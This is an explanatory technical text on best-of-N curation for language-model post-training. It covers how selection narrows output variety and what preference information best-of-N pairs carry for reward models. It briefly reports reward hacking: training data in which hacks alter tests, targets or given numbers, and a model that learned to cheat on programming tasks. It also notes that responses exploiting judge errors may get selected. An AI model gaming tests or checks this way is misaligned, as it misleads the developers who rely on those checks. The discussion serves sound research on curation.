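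Reading a sample of the data before training is simpler. When 1.2% of the examples contain hacks, someone who reads 300 at random has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. In *Countdown-Code*, a program could check all 15,599 examples, because every hack changes the test, the target or the given numbers, and no honest solution does.

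## How selection narrows the variety of outputs

Fine-tuning on the selected responses tends to make a model's outputs more alike. Some of this narrowing is intended, because selection is meant to remove dangerous or garbled answers, like those to the bleach question. But selection can also remove responses that are as good as the winner, such as a second correct proof or the other side of an argument. A single measure of lost variety doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

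### Wording, meaning and strategy

"Mixing them releases chlorine gas" and "You'd make chlorine gas if you combined them" differ in wording but not in meaning. Two solutions to a pair of equations can reach the same answer by different strategies, one by substitution and the other by elimination. Each kind of variety needs its own measure:

| Variety in | Typical measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
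| Wording | Distinct n-grams | Counts the different runs of one to five words, adjusted for length |
| Meaning | Embedding distance | Converts each response to a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then averages the distance between pairs |
| Meaning | Vendi score | Estimates the effective number of different responses |
| Strategy | Strategy coverage | Divides the number of distinct successful strategies by the number of attempts |

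The Vendi score is 1 for 16 identical responses and 16 for 16 completely unrelated ones. It also takes proportions into account, so two unrelated responses score 2 if each appears eight times, but only 1.26 if one appears 15 times and the other once. Strategy coverage comes from *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026). An agent that succeeds in six of ten attempts, using two strategies, scores 0.2. This measure can rise just because the agent succeeds more often.

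Measured variety also depends on which responses are compared. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated variety among responses to one prompt from variety across prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has no variety of the first kind, but its answers to different questions can still differ widely.

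For tasks with a checkable answer, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. With a success rate of $p$ on a problem, it is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for finding a good answer in a pool. To estimate it from $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, they calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average over problems. Two correct programs in 64 attempts give a pass@8 of 23.6%.

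Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, depends partly on how varied a model's answers are. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%, while one that always solves the same half of the problems stays at 50% because it repeats itself. But pass@k also rises when a model gets more accurate, and a model that writes the same correct answer every time scores 100%, so pass@k is informative about variety mainly when the models being compared have a similar pass@1.

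### How a slight preference takes over

Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good, but 20% of them have a certain style, such as a bulleted list, that always scores slightly higher. The style wins whenever the pool contains at least one example of it, so its share of winners is $1-0.8^N$:

| N | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of winners with the style | 20% | 49% | 59% | 83% | 97% |

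Only the order of the scores matters, so a consistent lead of a hundredth of a point is enough for a style to win. The effect is weaker if the style leads only on average. If scores are normally distributed and the average lead is half a standard deviation, the style makes up about 37% of winners at N = 16.

Selecting from a small pool can increase variety. At N = 3 the two styles are almost evenly balanced, which is more varied than the original 20/80 split. Variety then falls as N grows. A test with two or three candidates may therefore show no loss of variety, even if the same judge would almost always choose the same style from a pool of 16.

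Keeping one winner per prompt makes the narrowing worse, because the dataset doesn't show how close the other candidates came. If the judge had no preference between styles, each style would win on some prompts, and the model could still learn both. But when one judge with a preference scores every prompt, the same style wins almost everywhere. If the developer instead assigned a random half of the prompts to a second judge with the opposite preference, then at N = 16 the first judge's preferred style would win on 97% of the first judge's prompts and almost none of the second's, or 49% overall.

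Further rounds compound the effect. If the model copies the winners perfectly, two rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-16 and raise the style's share from 20% to 59% and then to 97%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that when a model keeps retraining only on its own curated samples, the average reward rises and its variance shrinks to zero.

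Mixing in original data helps only partly. If half of each round's data came from the original distribution and half from best-of-4 winners, the style's share would level off at about 59%, still nearly three times its initial level. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) also calls such mixing a partial remedy. It proposes alternating between conflicting reward signals from round to round, which works on the same principle as the two judges.

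### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

A dataset can also lose variety in its prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 50% chance that each candidate is acceptable, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. With four candidates per prompt, 94% of the easy prompts produce an acceptable response but only 8% of the hard ones do. If the developer keeps one acceptable response per prompt, easy examples outnumber hard ones by 12 to 1 in the training set. Keeping every acceptable response would raise the ratio to 25 to 1. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) keeps one correct response per question to limit this imbalance.

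Drawing more candidates helps with this problem. With 64 per prompt, 73% of the hard prompts yield at least one acceptable response, and the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1. A larger N can therefore make the prompts in a dataset more varied but the responses to each prompt less varied. A developer who wants more varied prompts without narrowing the responses could sample 64 candidates and pick at random from the acceptable ones.

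Lost variety can also spread from easy problems to hard ones. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, during reinforcement learning, models tried fewer different answers than the base model on questions they had not yet solved. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of selected responses may not have the same effect, but a model that learns to settle on one approach to easy problems could plausibly do the same on hard ones.

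### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The most detailed study of when training removes variety is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026). They tested 13 seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. Olmo 3 is a family of open models with public checkpoints from each stage of training. For each prompt they drew 16 responses at temperature 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before measuring variety, so the results describe final answers only.

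The models belong to three lineages. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on 2.2 million examples from more sources, without the reasoning. Both lineages then went through training on preference pairs and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

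| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, while Instruct lost more of its variety later and ended with about the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since the two lineages used the same methods in the same order. That seems likely, but their starting points also differed. Instruct's fine-tuning began with a model whose outputs had already narrowed, and this fine-tuning recovered a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. No one trained an Instruct model straight from the base model, which would have been a cleaner comparison.

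The responses became more alike in meaning even where their wording became more varied. On a story-writing task, Think's score for distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied. Averaged across tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective responses out of 16 to about 1.8.

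To separate the two losses, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 responses and again among only the correct ones. If training merely removes wrong answers, the correct ones should stay as varied as before. The share of the loss that persisted among correct answers depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Loss that persisted among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
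| Mathematics | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

So most of the narrowing on HumanEval came from removing bad responses, while most of it on IFEval came from removing good alternatives. The comparison needs at least two correct responses per prompt, so it excludes the prompts that are hardest for the base model.

The narrowing made sampling several answers less useful. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think was already right 93% of the time and had much less room to improve. HumanEval gives a better comparison. Think was ahead of Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but behind with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

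When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning first, its accuracy on HumanEval fell by 32%, but its final answers were about as uniform as before on nearly every task. RL-Zero kept its variety but was far less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on the school mathematics problems.

Other models wrote the fine-tuning data for Think and Instruct, so these results are evidence about curated data in general and do not isolate the effect of best-of-N selection. They suggest that sampling every candidate from one or two models risks narrowing the variety of outputs even before a judge selects among them.

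### Experiments with the selection rule

Early tests of best-of-N found little or no loss of variety, but they measured it across prompts. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model summarise Reddit posts. Reinforcement learning made its summaries of the same post much more alike. Picking the best of 16 left variety across posts about the same or slightly higher, in both wording and meaning. The main results include no best-of-16 figure for variety within a single post, where we would expect a loss from the style example. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that best-of-2 slightly increased the ratio of distinct words to total words across a dataset, from 0.100 to 0.103 in one configuration. A test with only two candidates is weak evidence about larger pools.

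In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that selection narrows variety. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, drew 100 responses for each of 5,000 titles, and fine-tuned the model on the response to each title that a reward model scored highest. They then drew 16 responses to each new title, or 80 words in all. The average number of distinct words fell from 47.8 before training to 22.8 afterwards. The same reward model scored the trained model's responses higher 83% of the time.

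The loss was much smaller when the untrained model used those words to write full paragraphs. Sixteen stories contained 704 distinct words on average, down from 766. The five-word task probably exaggerates the effect, because it gives the model almost no room to vary anything except the choice the judge evaluates.

Their other experiment shows how a measure of variety can mislead. The model had to invent a person with a name, a birthplace and a job in a strict format, and it was fine-tuned only on responses in the right format. The number of distinct first names, as a share of valid responses, fell from 30% to 22%. But the share of valid responses rose from 46% to almost 100%, and a longer list of names has a higher proportion of repeats. The pass-or-fail filter therefore increased the number of distinct usable names, from about 1,390 per 10,000 attempts before training to 2,210 after it,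 even though the percentage fell.

### Keeping more than one good answer

The simplest remedy is to keep several winners per prompt. Anil and colleagues show that keeping the top K of a pool favours high scores less strongly than keeping only one. In the style example, the favoured style makes up 97% of the responses if the developer keeps the single best of 16, but 72% if the developer keeps the top four. Keeping more responses also lowers their average quality. If scores are normally distributed, the top four of 16 average 1.20 standard deviations above the base model's average, compared with 1.77 for the single best. Splitting the 16 candidates into four pools of four and keeping the best of each also yields four responses. This reduces the style's share further, to 59%, but lowers the average gain to 1.03 standard deviations.

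Removing duplicates is useful when a checker passes many copies of one solution. Suppose every candidate is correct and the base model uses solutions A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Picking a candidate at random preserves those shares. If the developer draws 16 candidates and keeps one copy of each solution, the dataset contains 36% A, 35% B and 29% C. Anil and colleagues use a version of this rule when generating molecules, where a program can tell whether two molecules have the same structure. For text, the Olmo 3 results suggest that comparing wording would miss most duplicates, so the developer needs to compare meanings or strategies.

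Lanchantin and colleagues go further and deliberately pick rare responses. Their method takes all the candidates whose scores fall within a set distance of the highest score, and chooses the one that the model was least likely to write. It pairs this with the likeliest response from the bottom of the range and trains on the pair. The distance is a percentage of the gap between the pool's highest and lowest scores. On the five-word task, it controls a trade-off:

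| Training data | Distinct words in 16 responses | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | not applicable |
| Best of 100 | 22.8 | 82.9% |
| Pairs of best and worst | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| Pairs with the rarest response within 10% of the top | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| Within 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| Within 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| Within 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

The 10% setting is slightly better than ordinary pairs on both measures, so variety can increase a little without reducing quality, but larger increases do reduce it. The paper's abstract reports 74.6% more variety at similar win rates, but that figure comes from the 30% setting, where the win rate is 16 points lower than with ordinary pairs. Rewarding rarity is also risky if the judge makes mistakes, since a response that exploits those mistakes may be rare too.

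Reinforcement learning needs a similar correction. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simplified model, each correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had. If training doubles the probabilities of two correct solutions that start at 20% and 1%, the common one gains 20 percentage points and the rare one gains only one. If the rare solution never appears among the samples, training can't reward it, just as best-of-N curation can't select it.

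The differential smoothing method gives extra reward to correct responses that the model was unlikely to write. It also penalizes unlikely wrong responses more heavily than likely ones, so that the model doesn't learn to make more varied mistakes. Compared with ordinary GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. In a separate comparison that went up to 8,192 samples per problem, ordinary GRPO ended 3.8 points below the base model, while the smoothed version ended 1.6 points above it. Accuracy and variety can therefore improve together, at least when a checker can reliably identify correct responses.

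### Sampling different strategies

All of these methods choose from whatever the pool contains, and 16 samples from a narrow model may be 16 versions of one idea. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata changed how the samples are generated. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first plans several approaches to a programming problem, either as a list or as a tree of decisions. It then writes one solution for each approach, with the approach supplied as a hidden instruction that is left out of the training data.

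They trained on 1,833 hard problems, which the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, ordinary sampling found correct solutions to 42 of them, and the tree method found solutions to 155. The table gives the averages for hard problems from two other benchmarks, after fine-tuning on correct solutions except where stated:

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
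|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 per problem | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, 64 per problem | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| The same at a higher temperature | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Tree of approaches, 4 per problem | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| List of approaches, 4 per problem | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| List of approaches, wrong solutions only | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

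Planned variety helped far more than a pool 16 times as large. The budgets don't count the extra call for planning, but that call is small compared with 60 additional solutions. In another test, the list method also beat training on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a pass@64 of 22.8% compared with 13.4%.

The strangest result is that training only on failed attempts at varied strategies worked better than training on correct solutions from ordinary sampling. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness. However, their methods also raised pass@1 about sixfold or more. The trained models were therefore better at each single attempt, so the higher pass@64 doesn't prove that their attempts were more varied. The hidden instructions may also have led to better-organised reasoning, which the model could learn from even when the final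 program failed. A control that gave every sample the same approach would help separate these explanations.

The content of the instruction matters too. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) tested different additions to the prompt and found that best-of-N improved most with ideas relevant to the task. Rephrasing the question produced nearly the same attempts, and unrelated text made each attempt worse. Developers who sample with an instruction and train without it should check the data carefully, because GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat when trained this way on honest programs.

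For agents that act in several steps, Ko and colleagues create variety partway through a task. They return to an intermediate point in a successful attempt, have a stronger model try a different action there, and check whether the new attempt also succeeds. Preference training then moves the model towards a set balance among the successful actions. If it would have chosen two of them 80% and 20% of the time, the target is 67% and 33%. Across three benchmarks, the method had the highest success rate and strategy coverage of the methods compared, including a version of Lanchantin and colleagues' method. On two of the benchmarks, collecting the branching data accounted for 10.5 points of the success rate.

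### When the loss matters

Narrowing the variety of outputs is mostly an improvement when a prompt has few correct answers, because most of the variation is in the mistakes. Someone who asks for the capital of France, for example, loses nothing if the model always answers the same way. Gai and colleagues tested how much variety helps by adding a general bonus for it during reinforcement learning. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 distinct correct solutions, but raised it by 3.4% on arithmetic puzzles with an average of 15.7.

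Losing variety does more harm if the developer plans another round of selection, because a model that has learned to write one kind of answer produces candidates that differ little from one another. One way to avoid this is to fine-tune an earlier checkpoint, as in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*.

In creative work, training a model can give each reader a better story while reducing the variety across readers. Karouzos and colleagues found that a language model picked the trained Olmo models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, while 16 from a trained model amounted to about 2.6. The trained model is the better choice for a person who wants one story, but a teacher who gives the same prompt to a class of 30 may find the stories too similar.

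Narrowing is most serious on contested questions, because the discarded responses may express other people's considered views. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, Think's responses lost 78% of their variety of meaning. This measure can't show whether any views disappeared, since responses could become more alike in tone and structure while still disagreeing. Think's responses still contradicted one another fairly often, though some of the contradictions may have been incoherence. A developer can check for lost views by taking a few dozen contested prompts, having people list the positions in 16 responses from before training and 16 from after, and looking for positions that appear only in the first set.

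## What a best-of-N choice reveals about preferences

A preference signal is the information a recorded choice contains about someone's preferences. When a judge picks the best of N responses, the record includes the winner and, if the developer keeps the rest of the pool, the responses it beat. Judges with different opinions can produce the same record. Suppose four judges score the responses to the bleach and vinegar question out of ten, and each considers anything below 5 unacceptable.

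| Judge | A (dangerous) | B (full explanation) | C (bare "No.") | D (garbled) | Reason for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 | It explains the danger |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | It also mentions the window |
| Third | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | It is the least bad |
| Fourth | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | It has the most detail |

When a judge picks response B from several candidates, the record shows only that choice. It omits how much better B is than the others, whether B is acceptable, which criterion decided the choice, and whether C is better than D. If the judge is a language model, it may also be unclear whose preference the choice represents.

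### Counting the comparisons

Sixteen candidate responses form 120 pairs. Choosing the best one shows which response is preferred in the 15 pairs that include it, but not in the other 105.

| N | Possible comparisons | Settled by naming the winner | Most bits in the choice | Most bits in a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 4 | 44 |
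| 64 | 2,016 | 63 | 6 | 296 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The figures are upper limits, because the judge's choice gives almost no information when one candidate is obviously the best.

Large pools are an inefficient way to find out what a judge prefers. A knockout among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons. Recording every result would give up to 15 bits of information, but recording only the winner gives at most 4. Comparing the same 16 responses in eight separate pairs would give up to 8 bits from 8 comparisons. Large pools can still be worthwhile for curation, where the aim is to find a good example.

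Fine-tuning on only the winners discards even the 15 settled comparisons. If the rest of the pool had been three copies of A, the training example would be identical.

### Best against random, best against worst

Developers can keep one of the comparisons by storing the winner and a loser as a preference pair. They usually pick the loser at random or take the lowest-scoring candidate. The second method needs a judge that can identify both the best and the worst response.

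The judge is less likely to misorder its highest- and lowest-scoring responses than any other pair. The judge in the earlier example, whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, orders about 70% of random pairs correctly. In a pool of 16, its winner is truly better than a randomly chosen loser about 81% of the time, and truly better than the lowest-scoring response about 96% of the time.

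Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used this in *West-of-N* to get more out of a limited supply of human comparisons. They trained a judge on half of the comparisons, sampled 64 responses to each new prompt, and used the judge to select the best and worst through a tournament. They then trained a reward model on an equal mixture of human pairs and these best-and-worst pairs. The table gives the results for summaries of Reddit posts. The last column shows how often the reward model's pick from 64 summaries beat an ordinary summary, according to a separate model trained on other human comparisons.

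| Training data | Agreement with people | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With random pairs labelled by the judge | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best-against-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best-against-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The reward model's agreement with people rose even though the new pairs contained no new human judgements. A likely explanation is that the judge was more accurate than the reward model to begin with. The judge compared two summaries at a time and agreed with people 72.5% of the time, the same rate as the final reward model, so the reward model may simply have learned to match the judge's accuracy. The new pairs also trained the reward model on the kind of text it would later score. The gains were smaller on datasets where the judge was less accurate.

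### What a reward model learns from the pairs

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models using the Bradley–Terry formula, which estimates the strength of a preference from how often each option wins.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* works out the result of fitting this formula to best-of-N pairs. It starts with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a new sample from the base model rather than a loser from the winner's pool. This version also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that no scores tie. Let $W(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ is the winner, and $P(y)$ its probability under the base model.

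1. A pair with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected occurs with probability $W(y)P(y')$.
2. The reverse pair occurs with probability $W(y')P(y)$.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that $y$ is the chosen one: $\frac{W(y)/P(y)}{W(y')/P(y')}$.
4. Bradley–Terry sets these odds equal to $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$, where $r$ is the learned score, so

$$r(y) = \log \frac{W(y)}{P(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The ratio $W/P$ is the factor by which selection makes a response more common, and it always rises with quality. The learned scores therefore rank responses exactly as the judge does, which is reassuring. But the gaps between the scores depend on the pool size. When each response is rare, the gap between responses at quantiles $u$ and $u'$ is $(N-1)\log(u/u')$. Converting the gaps back into probabilities gives the fitted preference for the better response:

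| Quantiles of the two responses | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 83% | 99.2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 64% | 85% | 99.99% |
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 52% | 57% | 81% |

The judge's preference is the same in every column, and it would always choose the better response. The 85% is therefore not the share of people who would choose that response, although it looks like it. The other 15% comes from weak pools of four, in which a response at quantile 0.5 wins and is then paired with a better response from outside the pool. With 16 candidates, a response at quantile 0.5 almost never wins. A developer who treats score gaps as strength of preference, or who mixes pairs from pools of different sizes, could be badly misled.

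In practice the loser usually comes from the same pool as the winner, so a perfect judge always ranks the same two responses in the same order. Fitting the formula then pushes their scores apart without limit, and the size of the gap depends on what restricts the reward model. If the scores are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the simplified version as N grows. The difference between the learned and simplified gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the best response is paired with a random one, and exponentially when it is paired with the worst.

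Wide gaps make the right order easier to learn from a few examples, because only a large error can reverse it. But nearly every pair from a large pool includes a response from near the top. Both responses come from the bottom half only if the whole pool does, which happens in 25% of pools of two, 6% of pools of four and one in 65,536 pools of 16. Pairs from pools of 16 therefore provide almost no direct evidence for training a reward model to rank two below-average responses to the same prompt. The model may need to do this if it later scores a weaker model's responses.

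### Tests of pool size and pool contents

In an artificial task with 16 possible responses, larger pools gave more accurate reward models when pairs were scarce. With 131,072 pairs, however, pools of two did better than pools of eight by up to ten percentage points.

On real prompts, with responses from Llama 3.1 8B judged by a Skywork reward model, larger pools again helped when pairs were scarce, but small pools never outperformed them. Training on 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 worked as well as training on 8,192 pairs from pools of two, though the pools of two needed half as many generated responses in total. The paper recommends large pools when preference labels are the bottleneck and small pools when generation is.

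The advice about labels depends on how many comparisons it takes to find a winner. A pool of N candidates takes N − 1, or 15 for a pool of 16, because every candidate except the winner has to lose once. The paper gives a maximum of $\log_2 N$, rounded up, or four for a pool of 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout. Finding 2,048 winners therefore takes 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the pools of two, so the small pools needed fewer labels as well as fewer generated responses. Large pools save labels only if the judge can pick a winner in one step, as a person might with a set of pictures.

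Another experiment, with pools of four responses and 512 pairs per dataset, made responses from one part of the score range more or less common in the pools. On safety data, the reward model improved most when the pools contained extra responses from the bottom 30% of scores, while extra responses from the top 30% made it much worse.

One theoretical explanation is that the learned gap between two responses widens when more of the base model's responses fall between them. Suppose a harmful response is at quantile 0.1 and an acceptable one is at 0.3. With N = 4, the fitted preference for the acceptable response is 96%. If adding mediocre responses moves the acceptable one to 0.5 while the harmful one stays at 0.1, the preference rises to 99%.

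Pools that are good for training a safety judge can be bad for fine-tuning. Under the paper's sampling procedure, the bottom 30% of responses would make up about 68% of the candidates. The selected response would then come from that bottom 30% in 22% of pools of four, compared with 0.8% of ordinary pools. A developer who wants both kinds of data should probably build separate pools.

In school mathematics, removing some middle-scoring responses improved results, while adding high-scoring ones made them worse. These results are harder to interpret because the test included only pairs in which the judge had scored the correct answer at least two points above the wrong one, so it can't show how the method performs when the judge is wrong.

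### Which loser to reject

Preference pairs can also train a language model directly, but the worst response in a large pool is then a poor choice for the rejected one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train four models with seven or eight billion parameters on pairs of the best and worst responses. As they increased the pool from 5 to 200 responses, the results fluctuated or got worse, after a slight improvement at most.

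They then picked seven responses from each pool of 200: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. This gave 21 pairings, so they trained 84 models in all. The best results usually came from choosing a response two standard deviations above the average and rejecting one two below it. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on this pairing had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, about three points higher than when trained on best against worst. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the average gave only 34.6%.

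Training on best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also contain an obvious error that the model rarely makes, in which case rejecting it teaches the model little about its ordinary mistakes.

The recommended method pairs the best response in the whole pool with the worst of five random candidates, which serves as the rejected response. The worst of five is meant to approximate a response two standard deviations below the average, but if scores are normally distributed, it would average only 1.2 below. Its exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the lowest-scoring responses in the pool. The extra sampling also brought little benefit. With 400 responses per prompt, the method reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best of the 400 with the worst, but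 an earlier project had reported 48.2% for best against worst with only five responses per prompt.

Pace and colleagues saw steady improvement up to 64 candidates, but they were training a reward model, and their main problem was wrong labels. Wider gaps between the responses in a pair make labels more reliable, which may help a reward model even when the same pairs are too easy to teach a language model much.

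### Learning from two weak responses

A comparison can be useful even when neither response is good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of responses written by weaker models. Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on both the preferred and rejected responses raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

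Another experiment used an arbitrary measure of quality, the number of bold headings in a response. Before training, a small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response.

| Training data | Headings after training |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| Three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| Two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| Three headings preferred to three | 6.1 |

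The preference pairs showed that more headings were better but not how many were enough, and the model eventually turned nearly every word into a heading. The same could happen with any quality that is good only in moderation, such as caution or detail.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. For its original preference data, GPT-4o judged responses from much larger models. They replaced this data with pairs of responses from two Qwen models, always treating the three-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

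The labels in these pairs always favored the larger model's response, without anyone judging the responses themselves. This rule matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time. Preference data can therefore improve a model without recording anyone's preference, so a good benchmark score after training on it is not evidence that the labels reflect what people want.

Widening the quality gap between paired responses helped only until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, all much stronger than Tülu, made Tülu worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that this training made Tülu less likely to produce responses that were better than its own.

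### Whether the winner is good enough

Because Bradley–Terry uses only the gaps between scores, no quantity of forced choices between two responses can show whether either is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a third option, rejecting both, and fix its score at zero. Each option's probability is then proportional to $e$ raised to its score:

| Scores | First response | Second response | Neither | First beats second when a choice is forced |
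|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| −2 and −4 | 12% | 2% | 87% | 88% |

An ordinary preference pair can't distinguish the two rows. Some datasets collect information that would distinguish them but then discard it. Rho and Lee point out that *HelpSteer2-Preference* let raters mark both responses as invalid, but preprocessing removed those examples.

Even when it is known what counts as acceptable, best-of-N can still select the judge's mistakes. In a small simulated test, a model continued film reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if its sentiment was positive. The number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though average quality also rose. Drawing the 32 candidates in two rounds of 16, with a pass mark that rose with the number drawn, reduced the mistakes to 63. The paper reports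 testing 1,000 prompts, but its other figures imply more than 1,000 accepted responses, so the change in the counts is more informative than any rate calculated from them.

For curation, an absolute pass mark on each criterion, like the gates described earlier, serves the same purpose as the third option. But the developer must get this mark from ratings or a checker, because a reward model trained only on forced choices can't supply it.

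### One label for several criteria

Many preference pairs come from a single overall score. Pace and colleagues built one of their datasets from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. They chose the response with the highest overall score and rejected one of the other three at random. The resulting pairs don't show whether the chosen response was more accurate, better written or safer.

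In the pool of six candidates from the section on criteria, B won with 6 for accuracy, 10 for fluency and 9 for safety. It has the highest weighted sum when the weights for accuracy, fluency and safety are 25%, 10% and 65%, and also when they are 20%, 80% and 0%. B's win is therefore consistent with a judge that puts most of the weight on safety and with one that ignores it.

More pairs narrow the range of possible weights only if the criteria conflict in different ways. If the safer response is also the more fluent one in nearly every pair, a reward model can learn to reward fluency and still predict the labels well. Such a model will score fluent but unsafe responses too highly. Pairs that set a clumsy but safe response against a fluent but unsafe one are therefore especially valuable, but random sampling may produce very few of them.

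### When the order is enough

Best-of-N needs only the right order within each pool, so the missing information arguably doesn't matter. The proof that best-of-N pairs preserve the judge's ranking seems to support this.

That proof assumes an error-free judge and unlimited data about a fixed set of responses. In practice, the same response seldom occurs twice, so a reward model has to generalise to responses that no judge has compared. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) notes that a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still confuse the second and third. This does no harm while the best one is in the pool, but it could lead to a wrong choice if later pools contain only responses like the other two.

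Even a perfect ranking within every prompt is not enough to choose between models when doing better on one prompt means doing worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Suppose two developers agree about both comparisons, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They would supply identical preference data, so any training method that uses only this data must choose the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. If training counts wins, a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt loses two to one to a model with slightly better wording on two others.

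Such trade-offs occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

Asking many people doesn't show how much an improvement matters, because Bradley–Terry infers strength from how often each side wins, which measures agreement rather than importance. Correcting a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would get about the same score gap, since nearly everyone would prefer the improved response in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two responses, which gives no frequency to measure.

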